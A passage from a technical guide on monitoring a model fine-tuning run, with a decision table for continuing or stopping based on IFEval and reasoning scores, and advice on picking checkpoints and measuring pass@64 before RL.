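The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about 1.4 times that of a single checkpoint's score, so two standard errors of the difference come to about 4 points on IFEval. The team can write down its rules before the run starts so that it isn't tempted to change them after a disappointing score.

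| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Scores fall before update 80, mostly because answers don't finish | Continue |
| Many answers still don't finish at update 160, and the share isn't shrinking | Pause and check the learning rate, then consider shorter solutions or a stronger model |
| Reasoning or instruction following improves by more than two standard errors, and the other holds steady | Continue |
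| IFEval falls by more than 4 points after update 160, and a second test confirms it | Stop, then add instruction data or lower the learning rate |
| Answers grow longer again late in the run | Run the full set on that checkpoint and compare it with the previous one |
| No score changes by more than two standard errors between full tests | Finish the planned schedule but don't extend it |

These rules would have let the earlier run continue to the end, because its IFEval score rose between updates 160 and 640. They would probably have stopped the 16-epoch run that used a constant default learning rate, where IFEval fell by about 6 points.

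If the best checkpoint comes from the middle of a run, a new run with a shorter schedule may do even better. At update 320, the learning rate in the eight-epoch schedule is still well above zero, whereas a four-epoch schedule would have brought it down to zero.

The team chooses its final checkpoint using one year of the AIME and half the prompts or problems in each of the other tests, then reports scores on the rest. If the model will go on to RL, the team also keeps the checkpoints from updates 160, 320 and 640 and measures pass@64 on 100 held-out maths problems, sampling 128 answers per problem. If pass@64 has fallen since update 320 while single-attempt accuracy has risen, the earlier checkpoint is probably the better one to start RL from. The team should run the instruction-following tests again after RL, since pass@64 on maths problems can't predict those scores.
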